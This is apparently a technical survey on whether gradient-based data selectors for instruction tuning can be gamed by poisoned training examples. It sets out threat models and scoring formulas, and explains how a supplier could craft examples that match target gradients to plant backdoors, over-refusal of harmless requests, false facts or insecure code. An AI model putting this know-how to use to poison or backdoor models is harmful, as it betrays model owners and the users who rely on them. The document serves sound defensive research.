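# Robustness of gradient-based data selection for instruction tuning to poisoned examples

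## Instruction tuning, data selection and poisoned examples

Instruction tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from pairs of instructions and responses to do what a user asks. Developers often have far more pairs than they want to train on, so they use automatic methods to choose a subset. One such method, gradient-based data selection, favours pairs whose effect on the model's parameters most resembles that of a few examples of a task the developer cares about. Many of the pairs come from outside the developer's organisation, which raises the question of whether someone who supplies them can write harmful ones that the method will select.

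### Instruction tuning and the gradient of one example

A language model first learns from a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Instruction tuning comes next, often to prepare the model for training on human feedback. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies which argue that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that instruction tuning mainly steers abilities the model already has. On that view, a small dataset can greatly improve or worsen a model's behaviour.

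Each training example consists of an instruction and a response. The model assigns a probability to every token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one), given the instruction and the tokens before it. The loss on the example is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | instruction, tokens 1 to t−1)

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, and the sum runs over all of them. A low loss means the model is likely to produce that response itself.

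The gradient of this loss is a list of numbers, one for each trainable parameter, that give the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. In its simplest form, a training step moves the parameters a short distance against the gradient, which lowers the loss on the example. The gradient also defines a direction in a space with one dimension per trainable parameter. If two examples have gradients that point in nearly the same direction, a training step on one also tends to lower the loss on the other. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions agree, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

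Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021), which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices whose product is added to them. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and training memory by a factor of three. With fewer trainable parameters, the gradients to compute and store are also shorter.

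### Why developers train on a subset

Model owners collect instruction-response examples from public datasets, data vendors and synthetic generators (language models that write training examples), as Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*. These examples form the candidate pool, which can be very large. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled pools of up to 5.8 million examples from the datasets behind two openly documented model families.

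Training on all the available data costs more money and can produce a worse model than training on a selected part of it. The Alpaca dataset holds 52,002 examples with responses written by an OpenAI model, and many of those responses are wrong or irrelevant. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) kept 9,229 of these examples, which cut the training time for a model with 7 billion parameters from 80 minutes to 14. GPT-4 judged the resulting models better than those trained on the full set in all four collections of test instructions. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that training on a selected 5% of about 270,000 examples often gave better results on a target task than training on all of them.

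These gains do not always hold for larger pools. Ivison and colleagues report that many selection methods did worse than random selection when the pool grew to millions of examples. On a pool of 200,000 examples, LESS averaged 44.2 points across seven evaluations, against 42.2 for a random sample balanced across data sources and 46.4 for a method that needs less compute and compares the model's internal representations of texts. They did not run LESS on the pool of 5.8 million examples because it would have had to compute gradients over the entire pool three times.

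### What selectors score

A selector scores every candidate and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) defines the task as finding the subset of k examples that gives the model the strongest ability to follow instructions. Nobody can train a model on every possible subset, so each selector uses a score as a stand-in for usefulness. The selection budget, b, is the share of the pool that the owner keeps. An owner who keeps 150 of 1,000 candidates has a budget of 15%.

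Selectors differ in what the score measures:

- LESS scores gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between a candidate's gradient and the gradient of the target set, a handful of examples of the task that the developer wants to improve.
- IFD (instruction-following difficulty), from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, divides the loss on a response given its instruction by the loss on the response alone, and favours candidates with a high ratio, where the instruction helps the model little.
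- AlpaGasus asks ChatGPT to grade each example for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5 and keeps those with at least 4.5.
- DEITA, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains smaller models to predict ChatGPT's ratings of complexity and quality, and then picks high-scoring examples that differ enough from those already chosen.

Of these four methods, only LESS needs a target set. AlpaGasus gives a candidate example the same grade whether the developer wants a model that is better at mathematics or at translation, while the example's LESS score can change completely. A supplier who wants to game LESS therefore also has to find out or guess what the target set contains. A successful attack on IFD or DEITA does not establish that the same attack would work on LESS.

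### Poisoned examples and payloads

A poisoned example is a training example that someone has written or altered to teach the model a behaviour its owner does not want. This behaviour is called the payload.

A backdoor is a payload that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples can install one. In one experiment, the trigger was the name of a film character. Across thirteen tasks absent from the training data, the poisoned models nearly always classed negative passages containing the name as positive. Their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall, so standard benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

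A trigger can also be a whole topic. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) reports experiments in which poisoned examples about a chosen topic made up about 0.5% of a 52,000-example dataset. Adding clean examples on the same topic weakened the poison's effect. Data selection could therefore change the strength of a backdoor by keeping or dropping either the poisoned examples or the clean ones that counteract them.

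Other payloads need no trigger and appear across ordinary use. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested two of these, inserting a brand name into answers and refusing harmless requests with a plausible excuse, known as over-refusal. Poisoned examples made up between 1% and 10% of the training data. The poisoned responses were fluent and addressed the instruction, which makes them hard to find by reading. The trained models also remained fluent. Ren and colleagues also studied over-refusal, along with false facts and insecure code.

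The poisoning experiments of 2023 put poisoned examples directly into the training data, while research on data selection has mostly assumed that data suppliers are honest. Ren and colleagues point to a gap between these two literatures, because a poisoned example in a real pipeline may first have to score higher than thousands of clean ones to be selected.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker may know and what the attacker cannot do. Here the attacker is a supplier whose examples enter the candidate pool, which doesn't require breaking into any system. Wan and colleagues point out that anyone can submit to Super-NaturalInstructions, a large public collection of training tasks, and that OpenAI has gathered training prompts from its customers. Some crowd-sourcing projects also let volunteers sign up anonymously. An adaptive supplier not only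 adds bad examples but also designs them to score well with the selector.

To do this for a gradient-based selector, the supplier would want to know about the model, the selector and the target set. The weights of the owner's model may be secret, but the supplier can substitute a related public model, as Wan and colleagues did when preparing their poison. Xia and colleagues found that examples chosen with a small model's gradients also benefit larger models and models from other families. That finding concerns unpoisoned data, but it gives a supplier some reason to hope that scores from a substitute model will carry over. The selection method may also be public, since the code for LESS and IFD is. A supplier can use it to build a replica, a private copy or imitation of the selector, and score candidates before submitting them.

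The target set is harder for a supplier to identify. Xia and colleagues drew theirs from public benchmarks, and a supplier who guesses which benchmark an owner uses may be able to find the same examples or very similar ones. If the owner writes a private target set from the company's own tasks, the supplier has only a rough idea of its content. Experiments that use an exact copy of the target set therefore assume a better-informed attacker than many owners would face.

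Ren and colleagues allow their supplier to use a replica and consider feedback ranging from full scores through coarse grades to none. Their supplier cannot change the selector, the training procedure, the evaluation or the clean part of the pool, and cannot see which examples the owner selects. The supplier can use a replica to rank its own candidates, but not to find the score needed for selection, because that depends on everyone else's examples and on the budget.

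Tampering with the target set is a separate threat. An attacker who can edit its few examples can change the selection criterion without touching the candidate pool. For TyDi QA, a question-answering benchmark in nine languages, Xia and colleagues used nine target examples, one per language, so replacing one example would replace the entire target for that language. The attacker would need write access to the owner's files or to the source from which the owner copies the target examples. Ordinary data suppliers don't have this access, but a selector's resistance to poisoned candidates doesn't show that it would resist an attacker who does.

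### Selection and harm as separate measurements

An attack through the candidate pool succeeds only if the selector keeps the poisoned examples and training on them then changes the model. Two numbers describe selection, and an owner who knows which examples are poisoned can compute both before training anything. The survival rate is the fraction of the poisoned examples in the pool that the selector keeps. Enrichment, written E, is the poisoned share of the selected subset divided by the poisoned share of the pool.

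Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are poisoned, and the selector keeps 150, 45 of them poisoned. The survival rate is 45 out of 100, or 45%. Poison makes up 10% of the pool and 30% of the selected subset, so E is 3. The table shows other outcomes for the same pool and budget.

| Poisoned examples among the 150 kept | Survival rate | Poisoned share of the subset | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 2% | 0.2 |
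| 15 (expected from random choice) | 15% | 10% | 1 |
| 45 | 45% | 30% | 3 |
| 100 | 100% | 67% | 6.7 |

The selector concentrates poison when E is above 1 and dilutes it when E is below 1. E equals the survival rate divided by the budget b, which in the example gives 0.45 / 0.15 = 3. A survival rate therefore means little without the budget. If the owner had kept 450 candidates, random choice would be expected to produce the same 45% survival rate. With a budget of 15%, E cannot exceed 6.7, even if every poisoned example survives.

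A subset with a low E can still be unsafe. For example, if 1% of a pool of one million examples is poisoned, and a selector keeps 50,000 examples and halves the poisoned share, E is 0.5 but 250 poisoned examples still reach training. That is 0.5% of the subset, about the share used in the experiments with topic triggers.

The second step needs a trained model and a test of its behaviour. Two results from Ren and colleagues, neither on LESS, show why the steps need separate measurements. In their over-refusal experiments, poison made up roughly 9% to 10% of the pool. In the subset IFD selected, poison's share was about six times as high, and the trained model went from refusing none of the harmless test requests to refusing 94%. With DEITA, E was 0.93, so poison still made up about 8% to 9% of the training subset, but the model refused only 1% of the requests. The two subsets also contained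 different clean examples, so the amount of poison may not fully explain the difference in refusals.

The other result comes from a control experiment with false facts. Ren and colleagues trained one model on 200 poisoned examples chosen by IFD and another on 200 drawn at random from the same pool, with the same clean data added to each. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness fell from 36.2% to 30.7% in both cases. Each condition was run only once, but the result gives no sign that the examples IFD chose were more harmful than the rest. The selector could still affect how many poisoned examples reached training.

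## How gradient-based selectors score examples, 2017 to 2026

An influence score estimates how much training on one example changes a model's loss on other examples. Measuring that change directly would require training the model twice, with and without the example, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of candidates. Gradient-based selectors therefore estimate it from gradients. A supplier who wants a selector to keep a poisoned example has to craft the example so that its gradient scores well, and how hard that is depends on how the selector calculates the score.

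### From influence functions to a one-step estimate

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang used influence functions, a technique from statistics, to connect a model's predictions to its training data. The technique estimates how a trained model would differ if a given example had been left out of training. Xia and colleagues note that later studies questioned the robustness and effectiveness of these estimates, and that the estimates require a lot of computation for large language models.

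*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi et al., 2020) introduced TracIn, a narrower estimate that covers one training step at a time. Pruthi and colleagues used it to find mislabelled training examples, and Xia and colleagues adapted it for data selection in LESS.

The derivation is short. Write θ for the model's trainable parameters, z for a candidate, z′ for a target example and ℓ for the loss. One step of plain gradient descent on z moves the parameters to

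θ_new = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

where ∇ℓ(z; θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the loss on z′ changes by roughly its own gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

ℓ(z′; θ_new) − ℓ(z′; θ) ≈ ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · (θ_new − θ)

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

ℓ(z′; θ_new) − ℓ(z′; θ) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

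The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the target example's gradient is (1, 2) and the learning rate is 0.01. A candidate with gradient (3, 1) has a dot product of 5 with the target's gradient, so a training step on it should lower the target loss by about 0.05. A candidate with gradient (−2, 1) has a dot product of 0, so a step on it should leave the target loss almost unchanged.

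The score depends on the candidate's text only through its gradient, so two examples with different content get the same score if their gradients are the same. The formula has no term that distinguishes a harmful response from a harmless one.

To cover a whole training run, TracIn adds up the one-step effects. In the form that Xia and colleagues use, the sum runs over epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

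influence(z, z′) = Σ η_i ∇ℓ(z′; θ_i) · ∇ℓ(z; θ_i)

Here θ_i denotes the parameters after epoch i, and η_i the learning rate during that epoch. In practice, each training step averages gradients over a batch of examples. Under the same approximation, each example in a batch contributes in proportion to its own dot product, so the ranking of candidates stays the same.

To score highly on this measure, a supplier would have to submit an example whose gradient has a large dot product with the target gradient at every saved checkpoint. A longer gradient would also help, since doubling its length without changing its direction doubles the score.

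### Warm-up training

A selector can't compute this sum exactly, because the parameters after each epoch depend on training examples it hasn't chosen yet. LESS approximates the sum using a short warm-up run. The owner draws a random 5% of the candidate pool, trains LoRA matrices on it for four epochs and saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, after each epoch. In Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, these matrices hold 135 million trainable parameters, just under 2% of the model's size.

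Xia and colleagues tested how much the warm-up matters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects; TyDiQA, a question-answering benchmark; and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. With the standard warm-up, Llama-2-7B averaged 49.3 points across the three after training on the selected data. When the gradients came from the original model, without a warm-up, the average was 46.2, barely above the 46.0 from training on a random sample. Using gradients from one checkpoint instead of four gave 47.8. Warming up on the entire pool raised the average to 50.5 but takes far more compute.

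The supplier therefore has to match target gradients at checkpoints that only the owner has. The supplier can train a replica with its own warm-up on public data, but the replica's checkpoints, and therefore its gradients, will differ from the owner's. The supplier can also slightly influence the owner's checkpoints, because the warm-up sample comes from the candidate pool. A supplier who contributes 1,000 poisoned examples can expect about 50 of them to be in that sample, so the model that ranks the candidates will already have trained on some of the poison.

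### Different gradients for candidates and target examples

The derivation above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step using a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. LESS accounts for this by replacing the candidate's gradient with the step that Adam would take on that candidate:

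Γ = m / √(v + ε)

m = (β₁ m_old + (1 − β₁) g) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v = (β₂ v_old + (1 − β₂) g²) / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

In these formulas, g is the candidate's gradient, t counts training steps, ε is a small constant, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. The averages m_old and v_old come from the warm-up run. Target examples keep their plain gradients because the model isn't trained on them and the calculation requires only the direction in which their loss changes.

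With β₁ at the common setting of 0.9, the new average gives the candidate's own gradient a weight of 0.1 and the stored average a weight of 0.9. The stored average is the same for every candidate, so a supplier controls only part of the vector that LESS compares with the target. Reproducing that vector exactly would require the owner's optimiser averages as well as the checkpoints.

It is less clear how much the adjustment matters. In a test with warm-up on the whole pool, Xia and colleagues got an average of 50.5 with Adam steps, 49.7 with plain gradients and 47.8 with only the signs of the gradients. On TyDiQA, plain gradients scored slightly higher than Adam steps, 58.1 against 57.9. A supplier who leaves Adam out of a replica might still get a usable ranking, but the two versions could choose different examples even if their benchmark results are similar.

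### Random projection and cosine similarity

Storing a vector with 135 million entries for every candidate at every checkpoint would take too much space, so LESS multiplies each vector by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which reduces it to 8,192 numbers. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) states that such projections approximately preserve dot products if the reduced dimension is large enough. When Xia and colleagues cut the dimension to 1,024, the benchmark average fell only from 49.7 to 48.4, though they did a single run for each size.

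The random projection adds no real obstacle for a supplier. Any large enough random matrix approximates the same dot products, so a replica can use a different matrix from the owner's or skip the projection. The supplier still has to match the direction of the original vector.

LESS then compares vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores their size, because the dot product favours examples with short responses regardless of what they teach. An example's gradient is an average over the tokens of its response, and Xia and colleagues found that this average tends to be smaller for longer responses, possibly because differences between the tokens' gradients cancel out.

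The table gives the average length of the selected examples in tokens, followed by the score that Llama-2-7B reached after training on them.

| Benchmark | Random sample | Selected by dot product | Selected by cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 105 tokens, 46.5 | 11 tokens, 47.3 | 15 tokens, 50.2 |
| TyDiQA | 105 tokens, 52.7 | 20 tokens, 52.3 | 44 tokens, 56.2 |
| BBH | 105 tokens, 38.9 | 19 tokens, 37.4 | 101 tokens, 41.5 |

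Selecting examples by dot product did worse than selecting them at random on two of the three benchmarks. When the selector uses cosine similarity, a supplier gains nothing just by keeping responses short and has to match the direction of the target gradient.

Length still has some effect, however. The MMLU selection still averaged 15 tokens, probably because its target examples have single letters as answers. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, compared LESS with two methods that measure text similarity without gradients, and LESS selected shorter examples for all five target tasks. The length of target responses may matter too. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, found that tasks with shorter target responses tended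 to have higher average influence scores, with a correlation of −0.77 across six of their seven tasks. The seventh task didn't fit the pattern, and the correlation across individual target examples was only −0.08. They suggest that averaging over tokens may bias the direction of a gradient as well as its size.

### From cosines to a selected subset

For each checkpoint, LESS multiplies the cosine by the average learning rate of the corresponding epoch and adds up the results:

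score(z) = Σ η_i × cos(target gradient at checkpoint i, Γ(z) at checkpoint i)

Take two checkpoints whose learning rates are in the ratio 2 to 1.

| Candidate | Cosine at checkpoint 1 (weight 2) | Cosine at checkpoint 2 (weight 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 × 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.70 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 2 × 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.55 |

Both candidates have an average cosine of 0.20, but A scores higher because its alignment is stronger at the checkpoint with the larger learning rate. Xia and colleagues used a learning rate that rises briefly and then falls along a cosine curve. Ignoring the brief rise, if the rate falls to zero over four epochs, the first two checkpoints carry about four fifths of the total weight. A supplier would mainly have to match the target gradient at the early warm-up checkpoints, and a poor match at the last one would lower the score very little.

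A target set often contains several subtasks, such as the nine languages of TyDiQA. LESS averages the target gradients within each subtask, scores every candidate against each average and keeps the candidate's highest score. Suppose the scores in the table refer to one subtask, and that on another subtask A scores −0.20 and B scores 0.60. LESS gives A a final score of 0.70 and B 0.60, so A still ranks first, even though training on it should slightly raise the loss on the other subtask. If LESS averaged the scores across subtasks instead, B would rank first, with 0.575 to A's 0.25.

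Under this rule, a supplier needs to match only one subtask. The target set for MMLU has 57 subtasks with five examples each, so matching any one of 57 directions is enough.

Finally, LESS ranks all candidates and keeps the top 5%, with no minimum score. When Xia and colleagues plotted gradient similarities in descending order, a small group of candidates stood out, followed by a sharp drop and then a long, smooth decline. LESS scores each example independently of the others it selects. Xia and colleagues list this as a limitation because two identical examples get equally high scores, although the second probably adds little. For the same reason, LESS doesn't penalize a supplier who submits many similar examples.

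### What LESS achieved in 2024, and what it cost

The candidate pool for LESS combined four collections. Flan V2 and CoT, with 100,000 examples each, came mainly from existing language-processing datasets. Dolly (15,011 examples) and Open Assistant 1 (55,668) contained open-ended requests with human-written answers. LESS selected 5% of the pool, or about 13,500 examples. Xia and colleagues trained three models on this selection and on a random sample of the same size, with three runs per condition, and compared both with training on the full pool.

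| Model | Benchmark | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | TyDiQA | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | TyDiQA | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B | TyDiQA | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
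| Mistral-7B | BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat the random sample in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the full pool in five. On MMLU, however, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B scored higher before any instruction tuning (55.3 and 62.4) than after training on the LESS selection.

LESS selected examples that resembled the target set in more than surface features. For one Bengali question-answering example, a word-matching method and a method based on the model's internal representations both ranked Bengali examples of other tasks highest. LESS ranked an English example first, one that also asked for an answer from a given passage. LESS selected mostly Flan V2 data for MMLU and mostly CoT data, which contains worked reasoning, for BBH. If this pattern is general, a supplier can't rely on copying the target task's topic or language, and may have to write responses that involve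 the same kind of work.

Computing the gradient features took 48 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The stored features filled 17.7 gigabytes, and ranking the candidates for a new task took less than a minute. An owner has to compute the features only once for each pool. A supplier's replica also needs a warm-up run, but it has to compute gradients only for the supplier's own examples. At the speed Xia and colleagues report, computing gradients for 1,000 examples would take about eleven minutes.

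### Spreading the selection across the target set

Taking the best score over subtasks, as LESS does, works poorly when influence scores are larger for some tasks than for others. Dai and colleagues showed this with a pool of reasoning examples and a target set drawn equally from seven benchmarks for coding, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and instruction following. With Llama-3-8B and a 5% budget, LESS averaged 43.9 points, compared with 43.4 for random selection. At budgets of 10% and 15%, it scored half a point below random selection.

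Part of the problem was the scale of the scores. MMLU had the highest average influence scores of the seven benchmarks, although little in the pool resembled it, and LESS selected a disproportionate number of examples for it. Those examples didn't help much. At the 10% budget, the model scored 64.7 on MMLU after training on the LESS selection and 64.9 after training on a random one.

The remedy that Dai and colleagues propose, BIDS (Balanced and Influential Data Selection), makes two changes. It first normalises the scores for each target example separately:

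normalised score = (score − mean over the pool) / standard deviation over the pool

A value of 3 then means three standard deviations above the average candidate, whichever target example it refers to. BIDS builds the subset one example at a time. For each target example, it takes each remaining candidate's score minus the average score of the examples already selected, and it picks the candidate with the largest difference on any target example.

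Suppose a candidate scores 3.0 on a target example where the selected subset averages 0.5, giving it an advantage of 2.5. If BIDS then selects many similar candidates and the subset's average rises to 2.0, the advantage shrinks to 1.0. A candidate that scores only 2.0 on an underrepresented target example, where the subset averages 0.2, now has an advantage of 1.8, so BIDS selects it first.

BIDS averaged 44.6, 46.0 and 46.1 points at budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%, beating LESS and random selection at every budget. Without one-at-a-time selection, the averages were 44.3, 45.6 and 45.7, so normalisation accounts for a good part of the gain at the two larger budgets. When Dai and colleagues trained for four epochs on the 15% subset, the model reached 47.1, slightly above the 46.9 from one epoch on the full dataset.

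Normalisation replaces the raw cosine with a relative measure, so a poisoned example has to score far above the rest of the pool on at least one target example. Its supplier can judge this only with a good idea of what else the pool contains. BIDS also selects examples one at a time, which works against a supplier who submits many with similar gradients, because each one selected lowers the advantage of the others. A varied set of poisoned examples that matches several target examples would avoid much of this penalty.

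Round-robin is a simpler way to spread the selection across target examples. Ivison and colleagues used it with their method based on internal representations, and Nayak and colleagues applied it to LESS gradients. It cycles through the target examples, selecting the closest remaining candidate for each, until the budget runs out. If the best candidates for one target example have cosines of 0.70 and 0.65, and the best for another has 0.30, then with a budget of two, the maximum rule keeps the candidates with 0.70 and 0.65, while round-robin keeps those with 0.70 and 0.30.

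Under round-robin, a supplier's example has to be among the nearest candidates to some target example, but its cosine can be low if no other candidate is closer. An unusual target example would be the easiest to match because few clean candidates resemble it. But with nine target examples, round-robin fills about a ninth of the subset from each one's nearest candidates, so poison that is closest to only one of them can't fill much more than that.

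Nayak and colleagues also tested rules based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible. These rules spread weight from the target examples to nearby candidates and keep the candidates that receive the most in total. A supplier's examples are therefore most likely to be selected if they are close to several target examples. One variant also reduces the weight of candidates in crowded regions, which would make a batch of near-copies less likely to be selected.

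*Beyond Similarity* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) changed the selection rule in another way, by accounting for how candidates relate to one another. Its method, G2IS, treats each candidate as a node in a network and measures the cosine between each pair of candidates' Adam-adjusted gradients. It applies principal component analysis to the target gradients instead of averaging them, and keeps the first half of the components, which are the directions along which those gradients vary most.

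For each component, G2IS first selects the candidate whose gradient is closest to that component. It then repeatedly adds the candidate most similar to the last one added, subject to two conditions. The new candidate's cosine similarity with every example selected so far must be zero or higher, and adding it must leave the subset's combined gradient at least 80% as closely aligned with the component as before.

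Zhao and colleagues compared G2IS with LESS on three models, three candidate pools and five benchmarks, at budgets of 1% and 5%. G2IS scored higher in 89 of the 90 comparisons and tied in the other. Some margins were tiny, such as 64.84 against 64.81 on BBH. The margin was much larger when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 5% of the Flan pool and tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where it scored 62.4 with G2IS and 52.3 with LESS.

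G2IS can select a poisoned example if it matches a principal component of the target gradients or resembles the candidate just added. It excludes any example whose gradient conflicts with that of even one selected example. Once G2IS has added a poisoned example, it next adds the permitted candidate most similar to that example, so a group of similar poisoned examples could enter the subset one after another. This is an inference from the rule as written, not an experimental finding. BIDS has the opposite effect, because similar examples reduce each other's chances of being selected.

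### Cheaper gradients and the accuracy of a replica

All of these methods still need a backward pass for every candidate, the stage in which a model works back from its loss through all its layers to obtain the gradient. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, avoid it by using only the gradient of the output layer, the final set of weights that turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. That gradient has a simple form:

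g = Σ (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ

For each response token t, p_t is the vector of probabilities the model assigns to every possible token, and e_t is a vector with 1 for the token that appears and 0 everywhere else. Their difference is the model's prediction error. h_t is the hidden state from which the model computes p_t. p_t, e_t and h_t are all available after a forward pass over the example.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that computing features for a pool of 197,196 examples on one A100 takes 3.16 hours with LESSER and 56.16 hours with LESS. Part of the saving comes from dropping the warm-up and using one model state instead of four checkpoints. Compared with LESS on a single checkpoint, LESSER was 4.4 times as fast.

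Across four models, five tasks and three subset sizes, benchmark scores after LESSER and LESS selection differed by an average of 1.3 points in either direction. The average difference between LESSER and random selection was 2.6 points. LESSER's results were also close to those of full gradients in reinforcement learning tests, including one where half the problems had corrupted rewards.

The two methods reached these similar scores with very different data. When each selected 5,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, the subsets had an average Jaccard index (the number of shared examples divided by the number in either subset) of only 0.037. They shared roughly 360 examples, compared with about 130 for two random subsets.

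Zhang and colleagues explain the similar scores by finding that the examples LESSER and LESS select differ individually but have partly the same combined effect on the model. They compared the gradients of batches of 128 examples, the number processed in one training step, after subtracting the average gradient of a random batch. The median cosine similarity was 0.29 between LESSER and LESS batches, 0.53 between different batches from the same LESS selection, and about zero between random and LESS batches.

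To match LESSER, a supplier would need the right combination of prediction errors and final internal states. If the owner starts from a public model, the supplier can compute both exactly, because there is no private warm-up run or optimiser average to guess. Only the target set and the rest of the pool remain unknown, so LESSER is easier to copy as well as needing less compute.

The small overlap also matters for replicas of LESS. Earlier evidence that a small or unrelated model can stand in for the owner's came from benchmark scores, but LESSER shows that two selectors can lead to similar benchmark scores while choosing mostly different examples. A supplier needs a replica that predicts whether the owner's selector will choose particular poisoned examples, which is a stricter requirement than selecting useful data.

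A substitute model doesn't always select useful data. Xia and colleagues used three Pythia models to select TyDiQA training data for Llama-2-7B, which then scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7 points, against 52.7 with random selection. But when Nayak and colleagues selected data for Llama-2-7B with two SmolLM models of 135 million parameters each, both matched or beat random selection on all five tasks. A Pythia model of similar size did no better than random selection on several of those tasks.

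### Where gradient selection has an advantage

Published selectors often differ in both their features and their selection rules, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused an improvement. Nayak and colleagues varied them separately. They compared LESS gradients with the model's internal representations and with embeddings from a separate text encoder on a pool of about 198,000 examples and five target tasks.

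One experiment tested whether training on candidates closer to the target set gives a lower loss on that set. For each kind of feature, the candidates were sorted into ten groups from nearest to farthest, and Llama-2-7B was trained on 500 examples from each group. The loss rose steadily with distance when LESS gradients were used. The relationship was weak or inconsistent for the other features, and for some tasks the farthest group gave the lowest loss.

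Lower loss didn't always bring better answers, though. On four of the five tasks, training on the group nearest by text embeddings gave a higher test score than training on the group nearest by LESS, despite a much higher loss on the target set. LESS gradients are good at finding examples that lower the target loss, as the one-step derivation implies, and those are the examples a supplier has to imitate. But an example can lower the target loss without being good for training in other respects.

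The advantage of LESS gradients over other methods depends on the budget. Nayak and colleagues selected between 500 and 10,000 examples, or about 0.25% to 5% of the pool. LESS gradients with round-robin selection tended to give the best results at small budgets. At larger budgets their advantage generally shrank, rules based on optimal transport did better, and random samples became competitive on some tasks. The maximum rule from the original LESS did consistently worse than the alternatives on three of the five tasks, possibly because it selected examples close to only some of the target examples.

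Nayak and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the benefit of selecting by distance instead of at random. The bound includes a term proportional to B^(−1/d), where B is the number of selected examples and d is the number of feature dimensions. LESS features have 8,192 dimensions, so increasing B from 500 to 10,000 reduces this term by less than 0.04%, and the bound can't by itself explain why the measured advantage fades. They point out that the features may effectively occupy far fewer dimensions, in which case the term would shrink faster.

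The choice of pool also changed the ranking. With 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection, LESS gradients still predicted the loss on the target set, but no selection rule was consistently best across tasks, models and budgets. Internal representations and text embeddings often matched or beat LESS on reasoning, coding and mathematics, and LESS kept a consistent lead only on TyDiQA.

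Gradient selection with round-robin looks strongest at small budgets, which make it harder for a supplier to get a poisoned example selected but make each selected one a larger share of the subset. BBH has 81 target examples, so a budget of 500 allows about six candidates per target example, and a poisoned example has to be among the very closest to be selected. A budget of 10,000 allows more than 120 per target example. Ten poisoned examples make up 2% of 500 training examples and 0.1% of 10,000, and the highest possible enrichment falls from nearly 400 to about 20 as the budget increases from 500 to 10,000.

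## Why a poisoned example can match a target gradient: work from 2020 to 2025

In 2020, four years before LESS, researchers poisoned training images by altering them so that their gradients aligned with the gradient of a mistake they wanted the model to make. Training data that looks harmless can therefore have a gradient that an attacker chose in advance. A supplier trying to get poisoned examples past a gradient-based selector has a harder problem, because the examples' gradients have to match the model owner's task while the examples still teach the payload.

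### Matching the attacker's own goal

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on image classifiers. The attacker picks one test image, such as a photograph of an otter, and wants the trained model to label it a Labrador retriever. To do this, the attacker slightly changes a small share of the training images of Labradors and leaves their correct labels alone. Adding the otter to the training data under the wrong label would also work, but a human checker would notice it.

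The attacker knows the model's architecture, but not its starting parameters or the order in which it will see the images. Finding the best changes exactly would require retraining the model after every adjustment. An earlier method that approximated this retraining needed as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, by Geiping and colleagues' count.

Their shortcut is to compare gradients. Write g_goal for the gradient of the loss on the otter labelled as a Labrador, and g_i for the gradient of the loss on altered image i with its correct label. The attacker computes both on a model that is already trained and adjusts the images to make this quantity as small as possible:

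mismatch = 1 − cos(g_goal, Σ g_i)

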